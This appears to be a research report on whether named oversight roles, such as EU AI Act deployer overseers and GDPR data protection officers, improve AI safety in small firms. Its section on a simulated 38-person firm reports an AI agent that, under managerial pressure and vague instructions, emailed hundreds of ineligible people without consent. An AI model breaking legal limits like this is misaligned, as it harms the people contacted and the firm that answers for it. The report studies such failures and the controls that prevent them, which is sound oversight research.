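# Do named internal oversight roles make small organisations deploy AI more safely?

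## What a named oversight role is and how its effect can be judged

A named oversight role is a post, inside an organisation or attached to it, whose identified holder must watch over one kind of risk. The data protection officer, who monitors how an organisation handles personal data, is probably the best-known example. A safety representative speaks for fellow workers about hazards, a "competent person" helps the employer prevent accidents, and on building sites a coordinator tries to keep one contractor's work from endangering another's. Many American restaurants employ a certified kitchen manager, trained in food safety. In England's National Health Service, clinical safety officers oversee the risks of health software.

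Lawmakers are now applying the idea to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and places part of that duty on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. A deployer may be a bank with a compliance department or a recruitment agency with nine staff, and hardly anyone has studied whether naming an overseer makes such a small organisation any safer. Most of the usable evidence comes from the older roles because researchers have had far longer to study them.

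Strictly defined, a named internal oversight role gives one person inside the organisation the job of noticing problems. A policy can set out how staff should use a chatbot with client data, but it gives nobody in particular the job of noticing when they stop following it. Each member of a committee can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem. This can happen even with two people. When Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worked through a hiring case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. An outside inspector is a named person with a duty, but works for the state and rarely visits. In EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, based on 41,458 establishments in 2024, 40% reported a visit from the labour inspectorate in the previous three years, down from 49% in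 2014.

An overseer is harder to distinguish from a worker who merely checks an AI system's output. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in. Their example is a tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who overrides a wrong flag is both a user of the tool and, for that moment, an overseer. But she is dealing with one patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns of errors across many scans, a governance committee then limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it where it fails. Here, a named oversight role means one with responsibility for how the organisation uses the system over time, not just for correcting single outputs. A dental practice that uses an AI tool to read X-rays has the same oversight work to do, with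 perhaps four staff.

### Why small organisations are a special case

The EU classes an organisation as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and medium-sized if it has 50 to 249. "SME" covers both, so a survey of SMEs can include firms with more than 200 employees.

In very small firms, the owner is usually the closest thing to a safety specialist. EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2019* asked 45,420 European workplaces for the person who knew most about health and safety there. That person was the owner, managing director or site manager in 56% of EU workplaces with five to nine staff, and a safety specialist without managerial duties in 45% of those with 250 or more. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety, the owner of a very small firm usually also handles sales, purchasing, accounts, production planning and personnel, and safety expertise in such firms is often very limited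 or absent.

A large company can place its overseer outside the department that runs the AI system and have them report to the board. In a firm of nine, the owner either takes the role or gives it to an employee who already has another job and who may need to contradict the owner. In *Safety and Health in micro and small enterprises in the EU*, Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues (2018) report from interviews in 162 firms across nine countries that owners and workers who work side by side tend to judge risks alike, and that both overestimate how well they control them. Some owners also resist formal risk assessment because they take a list of hazards as an accusation of neglect. An overseer from the same small team will probably misjudge the same risks.

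Small firms have the advantage of short lines of communication, as OSHwiki points out, and simple fixes can happen quickly, so an employee who convinces the owner may see a practice change the same day. Small firms also differ from one another. *The importance of company size and work organisation for work environment management* (Johansson, Berg Jansson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 articles, 31 of them on company size. Larger companies generally managed safety more systematically, but industry, finances, ownership and culture mattered too. One study in the review looked at biotechnology firms with 5 to 30 employees in Scotland and Norway and found safety procedures throughout the firms.

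Small firms have meanwhile adopted AI quickly and with little preparation. The ICSB, an international small-business association, reports that the share of small firms using AI across OECD countries rose from 7% in 2023 to 17.5% in 2025, when the share among large firms was 52.1%. Surveys of SMEs give higher figures because they cover different firms and use different questions. In OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, a representative survey of more than 5,000 SMEs in seven countries in late 2024, 31% of firms used generative AI. A third or fewer of those users were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues.

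Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026) found in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* that 61% of 2,018 firms used AI, but they reached those firms through online platforms and do not treat them as representative. Their figures on how such firms get digital skills are more useful: 32% search the internet, 29% hire consultants and 21% ask generative AI. Someone given an oversight role in one of these firms might well learn it from the kind of AI system they are supposed to oversee.

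A small organisation can appoint someone from outside to the role. A shared officer is one person, often external, who holds the role for several organisations. This gives a small firm skills it could not afford full time, but the officer is seldom on site. OSHwiki notes that an employer can never completely hand over its basic legal responsibility for safety.

### What the holder of the role needs

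*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions, drawn from earlier work, that an effective overseer must meet: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a tired overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Whether a person can meet these conditions depends a good deal on how the organisation sets up the role.

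Independence means the holder is protected from instructions, dismissal and conflicting duties. An office manager who chose the AI tool and now oversees it lacks independence even if nobody pressures her. Expertise means knowing the risk, and the work in which it arises, well enough to spot a problem and identify what would fix it. Time means hours that the organisation sets aside for the role and that other work does not take up. Authority means the holder can get a practice changed or stopped, either by ordering it or by reaching someone who will.

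An oversight role can fail through capture or symbolic appointment. Capture happens when the role-holder comes to serve the interests of the people they are supposed to check. It can happen slowly and without bad faith, for instance when the holder needs those people's goodwill every day. A symbolic appointment is a post whose holder lacks the time, skill or authority to do the job, which theories of symbolic compliance try to explain. It may be worse than no appointment. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

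### From appointment to less harm

An appointment can reduce harm only through a four-step chain of effect. Suppose the recruitment agency uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The owner names the office manager as overseer (appointment). She checks fifty rankings a month and notices that the system marks down people with career breaks (activity). The recruiters stop rejecting anyone based on the ranking alone (changed practice), so fewer good candidates lose out (less harm).

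Oversight can fail at any step. The office manager may never find time for the fifty rankings, or she may find the pattern but fail to persuade the owner. The recruiters may change the procedure but keep trusting the ranking out of habit. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the last step, whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is surely the right standard.

Most studies go no further than the second step. They count appointments or what appointees do, such as training sessions, inspections and completed risk assessments. In EU-OSHA's 2024 survey, 76% of establishments in the EU reported regular risk assessments, but the agency cautions that this figure indicates nothing about their quality. The person who knows most about safety in each workplace answers the survey, so many respondents are reporting on their own work. Evidence on later steps is less encouraging. Baldock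 and colleagues' survey of small British firms, included in the Swedish review, found no statistical link between knowing safety law and improving the work environment.

Researchers have a practical reason to stop short of measuring harm. A questionnaire can record an appointment in one line, whereas harm is rare in any single small firm and often goes unreported. Suppose that 5% of firms have an incident each year and that appointing someone halves this to 2.5%. By the usual statistical conventions, a one-year study would need about 900 firms with an appointee and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few studies of small firms are close to that size, so a finding of "no significant effect on accidents" from a few dozen firms is weak evidence in either direction.

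### The selection effect

Even a study that measures harm can mislead, because organisations that appoint an overseer differ from those that do not. Suppose 2% of 100 careful firms and 8% of 100 careless firms have an incident each year, and 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones appoint an overseer. Even if the appointment has no effect, 3.2% of firms with an overseer would have an incident each year, compared with 6.8% of firms without one.

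| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected incidents a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer appointed | 80 | 20 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 | 3.2% |
| No overseer | 20 | 80 | 0.4 + 6.4 = 6.8 | 6.8% |

Firms with an overseer have less than half the incident rate of other firms, but the whole gap is due to a selection effect. Careful organisations are more likely to appoint an overseer, which makes the role appear beneficial.

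Real small firms do divide roughly this way. Vickers and colleagues, in another British study from the review, surveyed 1,087 participants from firms with fewer than 50 employees and sorted the firms by their attitude to safety law. "Avoiders" cut costs and kept clear of the authorities, most firms reacted to demands as they came, and "proactive learners" built safety into their routines. The proactive learners would presumably be the most likely to appoint an overseer voluntarily. EU-OSHA reports that workplaces with a safety representative identify risks better, but this may be because of the representative or because the workplaces that appoint one were already looking harder.

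### Which study designs cope with it

Simply comparing firms with and without an appointee is the weakest method, because it produces exactly the table above. Comparing firms of similar size in the same sector helps, but researchers most need to measure how careful each firm is, and datasets seldom record that.

A before-and-after study is better because it compares each firm with itself. In the example, the rate would correctly stay at 3.2%. Timing can still distort the result. Incidents may be falling everywhere for other reasons, which a comparison group of firms that made no change would reveal. Firms also tend to act after something has gone wrong. Suppose that in the example only firms that have just had an incident appoint someone. In an average year that means ten firms, two careful and eight careless, which can expect 0.68 incidents between them the following year. Incidents would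 fall by more than 90% even if the overseers had no effect, a pattern called regression to the mean.

An even stronger design compares firms on either side of a legal threshold. If a law requires an appointment from 20 employees upwards, firms with 19 and firms with 21 should be much alike except for the duty. If the post is useless and each side has equal numbers of careful and careless firms, both sides will have the same 5% incident rate, and the comparison will correctly show no effect. Some firms will ignore the duty and others will appoint someone without it, so researchers have to scale the result by the difference in appointment rates. If the duty raises the share of firms with an appointee from 30% to 80% and the incident rate is one percentage point lower above the threshold, the post cut the rate by two points in firms that appointed someone because of the duty. The design fails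 if firms keep their headcount at 19 to avoid the law, or if other duties begin at the same number. Researchers also learn little about a shop with five staff from a threshold at 20.

A randomised trial deals with selection best, because choosing by lot which firms get an overseer tends to spread careful firms, and all unmeasured traits, evenly between the two groups. Such trials of oversight roles are rare because governments usually impose a duty on everyone at once. The firms that agree to take part may also be unusually willing to have an overseer.

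A good study design also does not extend the findings beyond the outcomes measured. A randomised trial that counts only completed checklists gives reliable evidence about activity but none about harm. A before-and-after study of accident claims gives less reliable evidence, but it concerns harm, which matters more.

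## AI overseers in small firms: the legal duty and the direct evidence

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. "Natural persons" means human beings, not companies. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, matches the European Commission's *Article 26*, a web page that predates the amendment.

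### Who must appoint an overseer, and for which systems

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a deployer as any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A sole trader can therefore be a deployer, and Article 26 has no exemption based on size.

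The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Annex I covers AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products, including medical devices, if an outside body has to assess the product. The recruitment agency's ranking tool would fall under Annex III, and the dental practice's X-ray reader would probably fall under Annex I. An office that drafts letters with a chatbot does not need an overseer, and most AI use in small firms is probably of this kind.

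A small firm can take on the legal duties of an AI provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, without noticing. Under Article 25, this happens when a deployer changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the agency's owner cancels the ranking tool and asks a general chatbot to rank applicants instead. The agency could then count as the provider of a hiring system and have to keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which are heavier duties than naming an overseer.

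### What the overseer must have

Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. Article 14 helps to define these terms, although it regulates system design and so mainly binds the provider. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the original 2024 text of Article 14. The provider must supply a system that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or tell the deployer which ones to put in place.

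If Article 26 is read alongside Article 14, competence would mean that the agency's office manager can tell a sound ranking from a bad one, and training would mean that somebody has shown her how this tool tends to fail. She would have authority if she could set a ranking aside, or switch the tool off, without the consent of the recruiter who relies on it. Support presumably includes working time for oversight, access to the tool's records and an owner who backs her up. The 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to the needs of small firms.

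One article's requirements can be met while the other's are not. A tool may have an excellent stop button in an office where nobody dares to press it, or a capable overseer may have a tool that gives no indication of why it produced an output. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. In a firm without its own specialists, the overseer will probably do mostly what the provider's instructions specify.

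Article 26 also gives the firm other duties that would naturally fall to the overseer. The firm must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell job applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. These duties bind the firm, so an overseer who neglects them exposes the employer to liability.

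### What the duty leaves out

Article 26 does not require the overseer to be independent. An owner may appoint themselves, the person who chose the tool, or the recruiter who uses it every day. The article does not protect overseers from dismissal, whereas EU law forbids employers to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job. Article 26 also sets no minimum hours and does not require the firm to publish the overseer's name or register it with an authority. It does not limit the role to employees, so sharing an overseer between firms seems possible.

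Some deployers have to explain their oversight to an authority. Under Article 27, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify the authority of the results. A small lender that uses AI for credit scoring would therefore have to put its arrangements in writing, but the recruitment agency, as a private firm that uses AI for hiring, normally would not.

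The law requires overseers to have expertise and authority, and arguably time, as a form of support, but it lets the firm decide how independent they are. This suits very small organisations in one respect, since a nine-person agency could hardly create a protected post. However, an owner who takes the role answers to nobody, and an employee in the role can be removed from it for questioning the owner.

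Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every AI system, including the chatbot that drafts letters. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for the change. It does not weaken the training duty in Article 26, so the agency must still ensure that its overseer is trained, though it has more leeway with its other staff.

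| | Binds | Systems | Requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025; present wording from July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Mainly providers | High-risk | A design that people can understand, override and stop | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |

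### New dates and little relief for small deployers

No firm has to appoint an AI overseer under the Act yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, but the amending law moved it to 2 December 2027. It begins on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU said it delayed the duty because technical standards and national authorities were late. Raposo (2026), in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has merely gained time.

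Some firms will be exempt from the duty for much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending law, one unit sold in time covers later units of the same type and model. If a vendor launches a ranking tool in 2027 and doesn't change its design, the agency could apparently start using it in 2029 without appointing anyone. But vendors update software often, so the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

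The amendments do relatively little for small deployers. Small and medium-sized firms that build high-risk systems can now use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to the very smallest firms. Member states must consider the interests and economic viability of small firms when they set penalties. Neither measure lightens the duty to appoint an overseer.

### An AI agent in a simulated firm of 38

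A recent experiment illustrates the problems an overseer in a small firm might face. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, outsourced IT and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. The simulated firm gave a routine job to an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a database search.

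The agent had to email quarterly performance updates, but only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to direct marketing. The database held 415 fictional contacts and had flaws typical of small firms' records, such as contradictory duplicate entries and undated consents. In the main comparison, only 14 contacts were eligible.

Voroshilov varied the agent's standing instructions. One version stated the task and all three conditions in a sentence. The other said only that the agent helped the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov considers this second version typical of small firms, where the compliance officer knows the rules but the configuration omits them. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never named an ineligible group or gave permission to break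 a rule. When the agent asked whom it could include, it received a stock reply such as "Use your judgement".

| Condition, with six messages of pressure | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions written down | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Vague instructions | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Vague instructions plus Voroshilov's four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

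If the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as 4 against 13 would turn up in only about one in 400 such experiments. Voroshilov's summary reports two breaches in fifteen for the written purpose, but that figure comes from a milder version with three messages. In the worst run with vague instructions, the agent emailed 220 people. About 94% of them were ineligible for some reason, and 131 (60%) had no demonstrable consent. In Hong Kong, marketing to people without their consent is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

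The written purpose mattered because the agent could apply the rules once it had them. When its instructions included the conditions, it repeatedly rejected the manager's hints, and in one run it cited the privacy ordinance, which its instructions did not mention. Without the conditions, it had to guess which of 415 people the firm could lawfully contact, and the manager kept pressing it to include more. Which rule it broke depended on the firm's records. With one version of the database it dropped the investor requirement but followed the consent rule, while with another it dropped the consent rule in all fifteen runs. Two firms that buy the same agent could therefore find it breaking different rules.

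Each email was correct and polite, so a person who read them before they went out would have found nothing wrong. The breach was in the list of recipients. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires human review of AI output in high-risk uses, and Voroshilov argues that such review cannot catch this failure. A reviewer who looked up every recipient would have caught it, but few people would do that for 220 routine messages.

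The experiment suggests more useful work for an overseer. They could write the purpose into the configuration, limit the agent's search to eligible contacts, require an automatic check before each email and read the log of what the agent searched for. Together, these four controls from Voroshilov stopped every breach, and all 14 eligible clients still got their update in 13 of 15 runs. Partial versions also prevented breaches, but with only the log and the pre-send check, the agent kept trying to email ineligible people and in two runs reached nobody. An overseer could also clean up the records, because even without pressure and with clear instructions, the agent emailed one to five people per run whose duplicate entries contradicted each other.

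Much of this work happens when the firm sets up the agent, so a shared officer working two days a month could plausibly manage it. An overseer could also answer the agent's questions, which the simulated manager only deflected.

Voroshilov tested controls, however, not overseers. The controls would work just as well if the owner or the vendor set them up and nobody held a named role. An overseer might leave the instructions vague, or give in to the manager who wanted a bigger number. The experiment is evidence about what happens after somebody changes a practice, but not about whether appointing an overseer leads anyone to change it.

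The numbers also warrant caution because Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the breaches alone and sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong. The main results come from one DeepSeek model, and the check on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, had only two runs. Newer models may work out the missing rules more often. The study shows that the failure can happen and that cheap measures can stop it, but not how often it happens in real firms.

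### Whether people catch the errors

Other researchers have tested whether people in a position to notice an AI system's mistakes do so. The experiment closest to the recruitment agency's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and did so in 55% of cases, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues.

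The choice of system did make a difference. In its own account of the experiment, the European Commission (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it. An overseer in a small firm may therefore do more good by asking the vendor how the tool treats different groups before the firm buys it than by approving its recommendations afterwards.

The participants were deciding individual cases, and bias can be seen only across many. An overseer who reviews a month's rankings together should have a better chance of spotting it, but a small firm may not produce enough rankings. Suppose the agency's tool rejects 40% of ordinary applicants and 60% of those with career breaks, and that ten of the fifty rankings the office manager checks each month concern people with career breaks. She should expect six of those ten to be rejected. A fair tool with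 a 40% rejection rate would reject six or more about one month in six, so she could not conclude much. After a year she would have 120 such cases and about 72 rejections, where a fair tool would give 48, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. By then the agency would have turned away many people. A shared officer who could pool the records of several agencies using the same tool would see the pattern within a few months.

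Programming offers a cleaner test because researchers can check whether code is correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

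The share of hidden defects resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support choosing an overseer who knows the underlying work well, which at the agency would be an experienced recruiter, over the person keenest on AI, whom a small firm might otherwise pick. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little.

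Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they did not. This does not prove that slower checking finds more, since people who spot a problem also need time to fix it, but it is consistent with the idea that an overseer who fits the role around other jobs will miss things.

Attention also seems to fade quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The sample is tiny and comes from only six people, but Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom also described checking less after the system had done well a few times.

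Better design may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the record of an AI agent's steps. With an existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If this holds generally, a provider could follow the spirit of Article 14 and mainly make overseers faster and more confident.

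*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the system while it runs. The Hong Kong simulation supports the claim about reviewing outputs. Supervising an agent while it runs is difficult for a small firm, which probably bought it to avoid having someone watch the work. Automatic limits like those Voroshilov tested look more realistic for firms of that size.

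All these experiments are controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of most empirical work in the field and describes research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces as only beginning. The participants could also act on an error without having to persuade anyone, whereas an overseer in a real firm may have to convince the owner. The experiments therefore probably overstate overseers' power to act, though they may understate how well people oversee a tool they have used for months.

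### Checklists or measured performance

If overseers miss so much, regulators need a way to tell whether an oversight arrangement works. In a policy brief written while the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023) wanted human oversight to be tested first, and not relied on where the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made matters worse. Langer, Lazar and Baum set out two ways to test it.

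An overseer can pass an auditor's checklist and still miss errors. An auditor can ask whether the overseer has learned about automation bias, has been trained on the system and has a stop button, and a nine-person firm could answer such questions in an afternoon. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* would have passed a similar checklist, since they had the skills and tools to fix the code and a warning that the checks were incomplete, but they still missed 61% of the hidden defects.

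The alternative is to measure performance. Researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they catch and how often they are right to override the system. This tests much more directly whether oversight works, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the firm might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the overseer changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by measuring performance where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also point out that uncertainty about the standard could be hardest on small businesses without a compliance department, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

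Some errors are hard to score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of fairness in hiring. A provider may have built its tool to satisfy one statistical definition of fairness, but the overseer also has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, which means applying EU non-discrimination law. Courts have interpreted that law case by case and rarely by formula. Two competent overseers could therefore disagree about the same ranking of applicants, and a tester would have no agreed correct answer to score them against.

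For errors that have a right answer, a small firm could run a crude test of its own. The owner mixes 20 deliberately wrong outputs into the normal flow and counts how many the overseer finds. If she finds 8, her true rate probably lies between 19% and 64%. That is too imprecise to compare two candidates for the role, but it is enough to show that she misses many errors. The exercise may also train her. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that went without the feedback.

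### AI officers and AI leads

Some organisations want a broader post than the one in Article 26. Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, recommend an "AI Officer" after a six-month trial with 300 users at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences. The university built a single entry point for students and staff to use AI models from several companies. Its software sent traffic to European data centres by default, capped spending and restricted access to certain models.

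The technical team made the decisions that the software could not. It decided informally, without written criteria, which models to offer, who could use those hosted in the United States and which requests for direct access to approve. Nobody was clearly responsible for checking whether the AI companies changed their terms on data, although none did during the trial. Huijts and Suilen conclude that this arrangement would not work on a larger scale and that the university needs someone with the technical knowledge to judge models, the authority to set policy and responsibility for teaching.

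The trial gives a good picture of the work such a person would do, but it is not evidence that appointing one helps. Fontys ICT ran the platform without an AI officer and reported no privacy incidents. The automatic limits did much of the day-to-day enforcement, as they did in the Hong Kong simulation. Huijts and Suilen also believe that existing roles cannot absorb the job, but a firm of nine can only give it to someone in an existing role.

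Voroshilov, Gaudeul and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not place a named overseer in a working firm and record what changed. Surveys that compare firms with and without a named AI lead would come closer to the question, because they would at least look at real firms. But a survey carried out now would mostly measure the selection effect, since the Act does not yet oblige any firm to appoint an AI overseer and firms with a lead have generally chosen to have one. It could show which firms appoint someone and what that person does, but would give little evidence on whether customers or job applicants are better off.

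The start of the duty in December 2027 will not provide an easy test either. Article 26 has no size threshold, so researchers cannot compare firms just above and just below one. They could compare firms whose hiring tools came onto the market shortly before that date with firms whose tools came shortly after, because only the second group will have to appoint an overseer. But the design rules in Article 14 begin on the same day for the same systems, so if the second group treated applicants better, researchers could not tell whether the overseer or the tool's design was the cause.

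## Data protection officers

The data protection officer is the closest precedent for the AI overseer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint one and gives the officer independence, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not give the overseer. If named oversight roles work because of legal protection, data protection officers should be effective.

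The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, examined how officers fare in practice. Its report, *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), cites an estimate that more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2023.

### What Articles 37 to 39 require

Article 37 requires every public authority to have a data protection officer, except courts when they judge cases. Other organisations need one if their core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of criminal conviction data or sensitive data such as health records.

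The basic requirement to appoint an officer does not depend on headcount. A four-person company whose app tracks the location of 100,000 users would need one, while a furniture maker with 200 employees probably would not. The dental practice handles health records, but hardly on a large scale. Countries can add their own requirements. Germany, for example, requires an officer at firms where at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer, though a draft law would abolish this rule.

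The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. They can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies or several public bodies can share one. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the national authority, so outsiders can check whether the post is filled.

Article 39 requires the officer to advise the organisation and its staff on their legal duties, monitor whether they comply, and act as the authority's contact point. When the organisation plans a risky use of personal data, it must write a data protection impact assessment, and the officer advises on it if asked.

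None of these tasks gives the officer the power to decide. Under Article 38, an officer who thinks a practice is unlawful can tell the highest level of management directly, but management may go ahead anyway. Officers mostly give advice, and practice changes only if somebody with authority accepts it.

Article 38 protects the officer's freedom to give that advice. The organisation must involve the officer in all data protection matters and provide the necessary resources. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Officers may have other duties only if these create no conflict of interests. If the recruitment agency's office manager were its data protection officer, the owner could not order her to conclude that a use of applicants' data was lawful, but he could ignore her advice that it was not.

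An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The 2023 enforcement action

Twenty-five data protection authorities investigated the position of data protection officers in their countries during 2023, most of them with a common questionnaire. They contacted 42,875 organisations, of which 15,108 (35%) replied, and 19,087 officers, of whom 2,382 (12%) replied.

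The authorities surveyed very different groups. Austria's authority questioned eleven banks and Denmark's questioned municipalities, while the Spanish and Dutch authorities wrote to every officer registered with them. One authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257. The EDPB then averaged the national percentages, so one reply in the smallest sample affected the European figure about a thousand times as much as one in the largest.

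The questionnaire had no question about organisation size, so the statistical annex cannot give separate results for officers in small organisations. Small organisations may also be under-represented, because an officer who serves several of them may have replied only once.

**Missing appointments.** Only 12 organisations admitted they had no officer although the law required one. Some said they hired outside help when they felt they needed it, and others said their officer had quit and they could not find a successor. The EDPB thinks it highly unlikely that this number reflects the true extent of the problem. Some authorities took their addresses from registers of appointed officers, so they were unlikely to reach organisations without one. In other checks, Ireland's authority identified 77 public bodies in 2020 as potentially breaking the rules, and France's ordered 22 municipalities in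 May 2022 to appoint an officer.

In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time. Among officers who answered for themselves, 17% said they could give the role at most a tenth of their working hours.

**Training.** Only about a quarter of respondents reported more than 32 hours of training a year, though this was the most common answer. Most officers had 24 hours or less, and 4% had none. A quarter of organisations did not require expert knowledge of data protection law for the post, although Article 37 does.

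Some data protection officers have conflicting duties. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents placed their officer in the highest management. A median of 17% said that their officer took part in decisions about how to process personal data, which the officer is then supposed to review. In Belgium, 19% of officers also worked in IT or information security and 12% in management, according to the EDPB's *Appendix 1.2* (2024), a collection of national reports. Some organisations interfered more directly. A median of 14% said that their officer received instructions on how to do the job.

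**Reporting lines.** On average, 17% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to top management, and 45% said the officer reported once or twice a year. In Estonia, half of the respondents did not report regularly to management, and some officers were office workers with other jobs. A firm of nine needs no formal reporting line, since the officer and the owner probably see each other every day. Keeping the officer's duties separate from other work is much harder in a firm that small.

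The closest available breakdown by type of organisation is between public and private bodies. In the four countries whose authorities questioned only private organisations, 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient. In the six that questioned only public bodies, 66% did. Belgium's authority found a similar gap within the country, where 61% of public-sector respondents thought their resources insufficient, compared with 33% in the private sector. Public bodies must appoint an officer whether or not they see a use for one, whereas some private firms choose to. Compulsion may therefore lead to more officers with too few resources, although tight public budgets could explain the gap just as well.

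### Why the answers may flatter

Organisations supplied 86% of the replies, describing their own compliance to an authority that can fine them. Their answers were more positive than the officers' answers.

| | Organisations' answers | Officers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer can spend more than 90% of working hours on the role | 35% | 22% |
| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
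| The organisation consults the officer every time | 28% | 21% |
| The organisation follows the officer's advice "very well" | 61% | 47% |

The gap is in the same direction in every row, as we would expect if organisations embellish their answers. But most authorities asked only organisations or only officers, so the two columns largely cover different countries, and national differences may explain part of the gap.

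Officers have reasons to describe their position too favourably, since few people like to report that nobody listens to them and a critical answer may get back to their employer. When the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions questioned their data protection officers, 18 did not say how much time they could give the role. The authority suspected that some feared the consequences of answering honestly.

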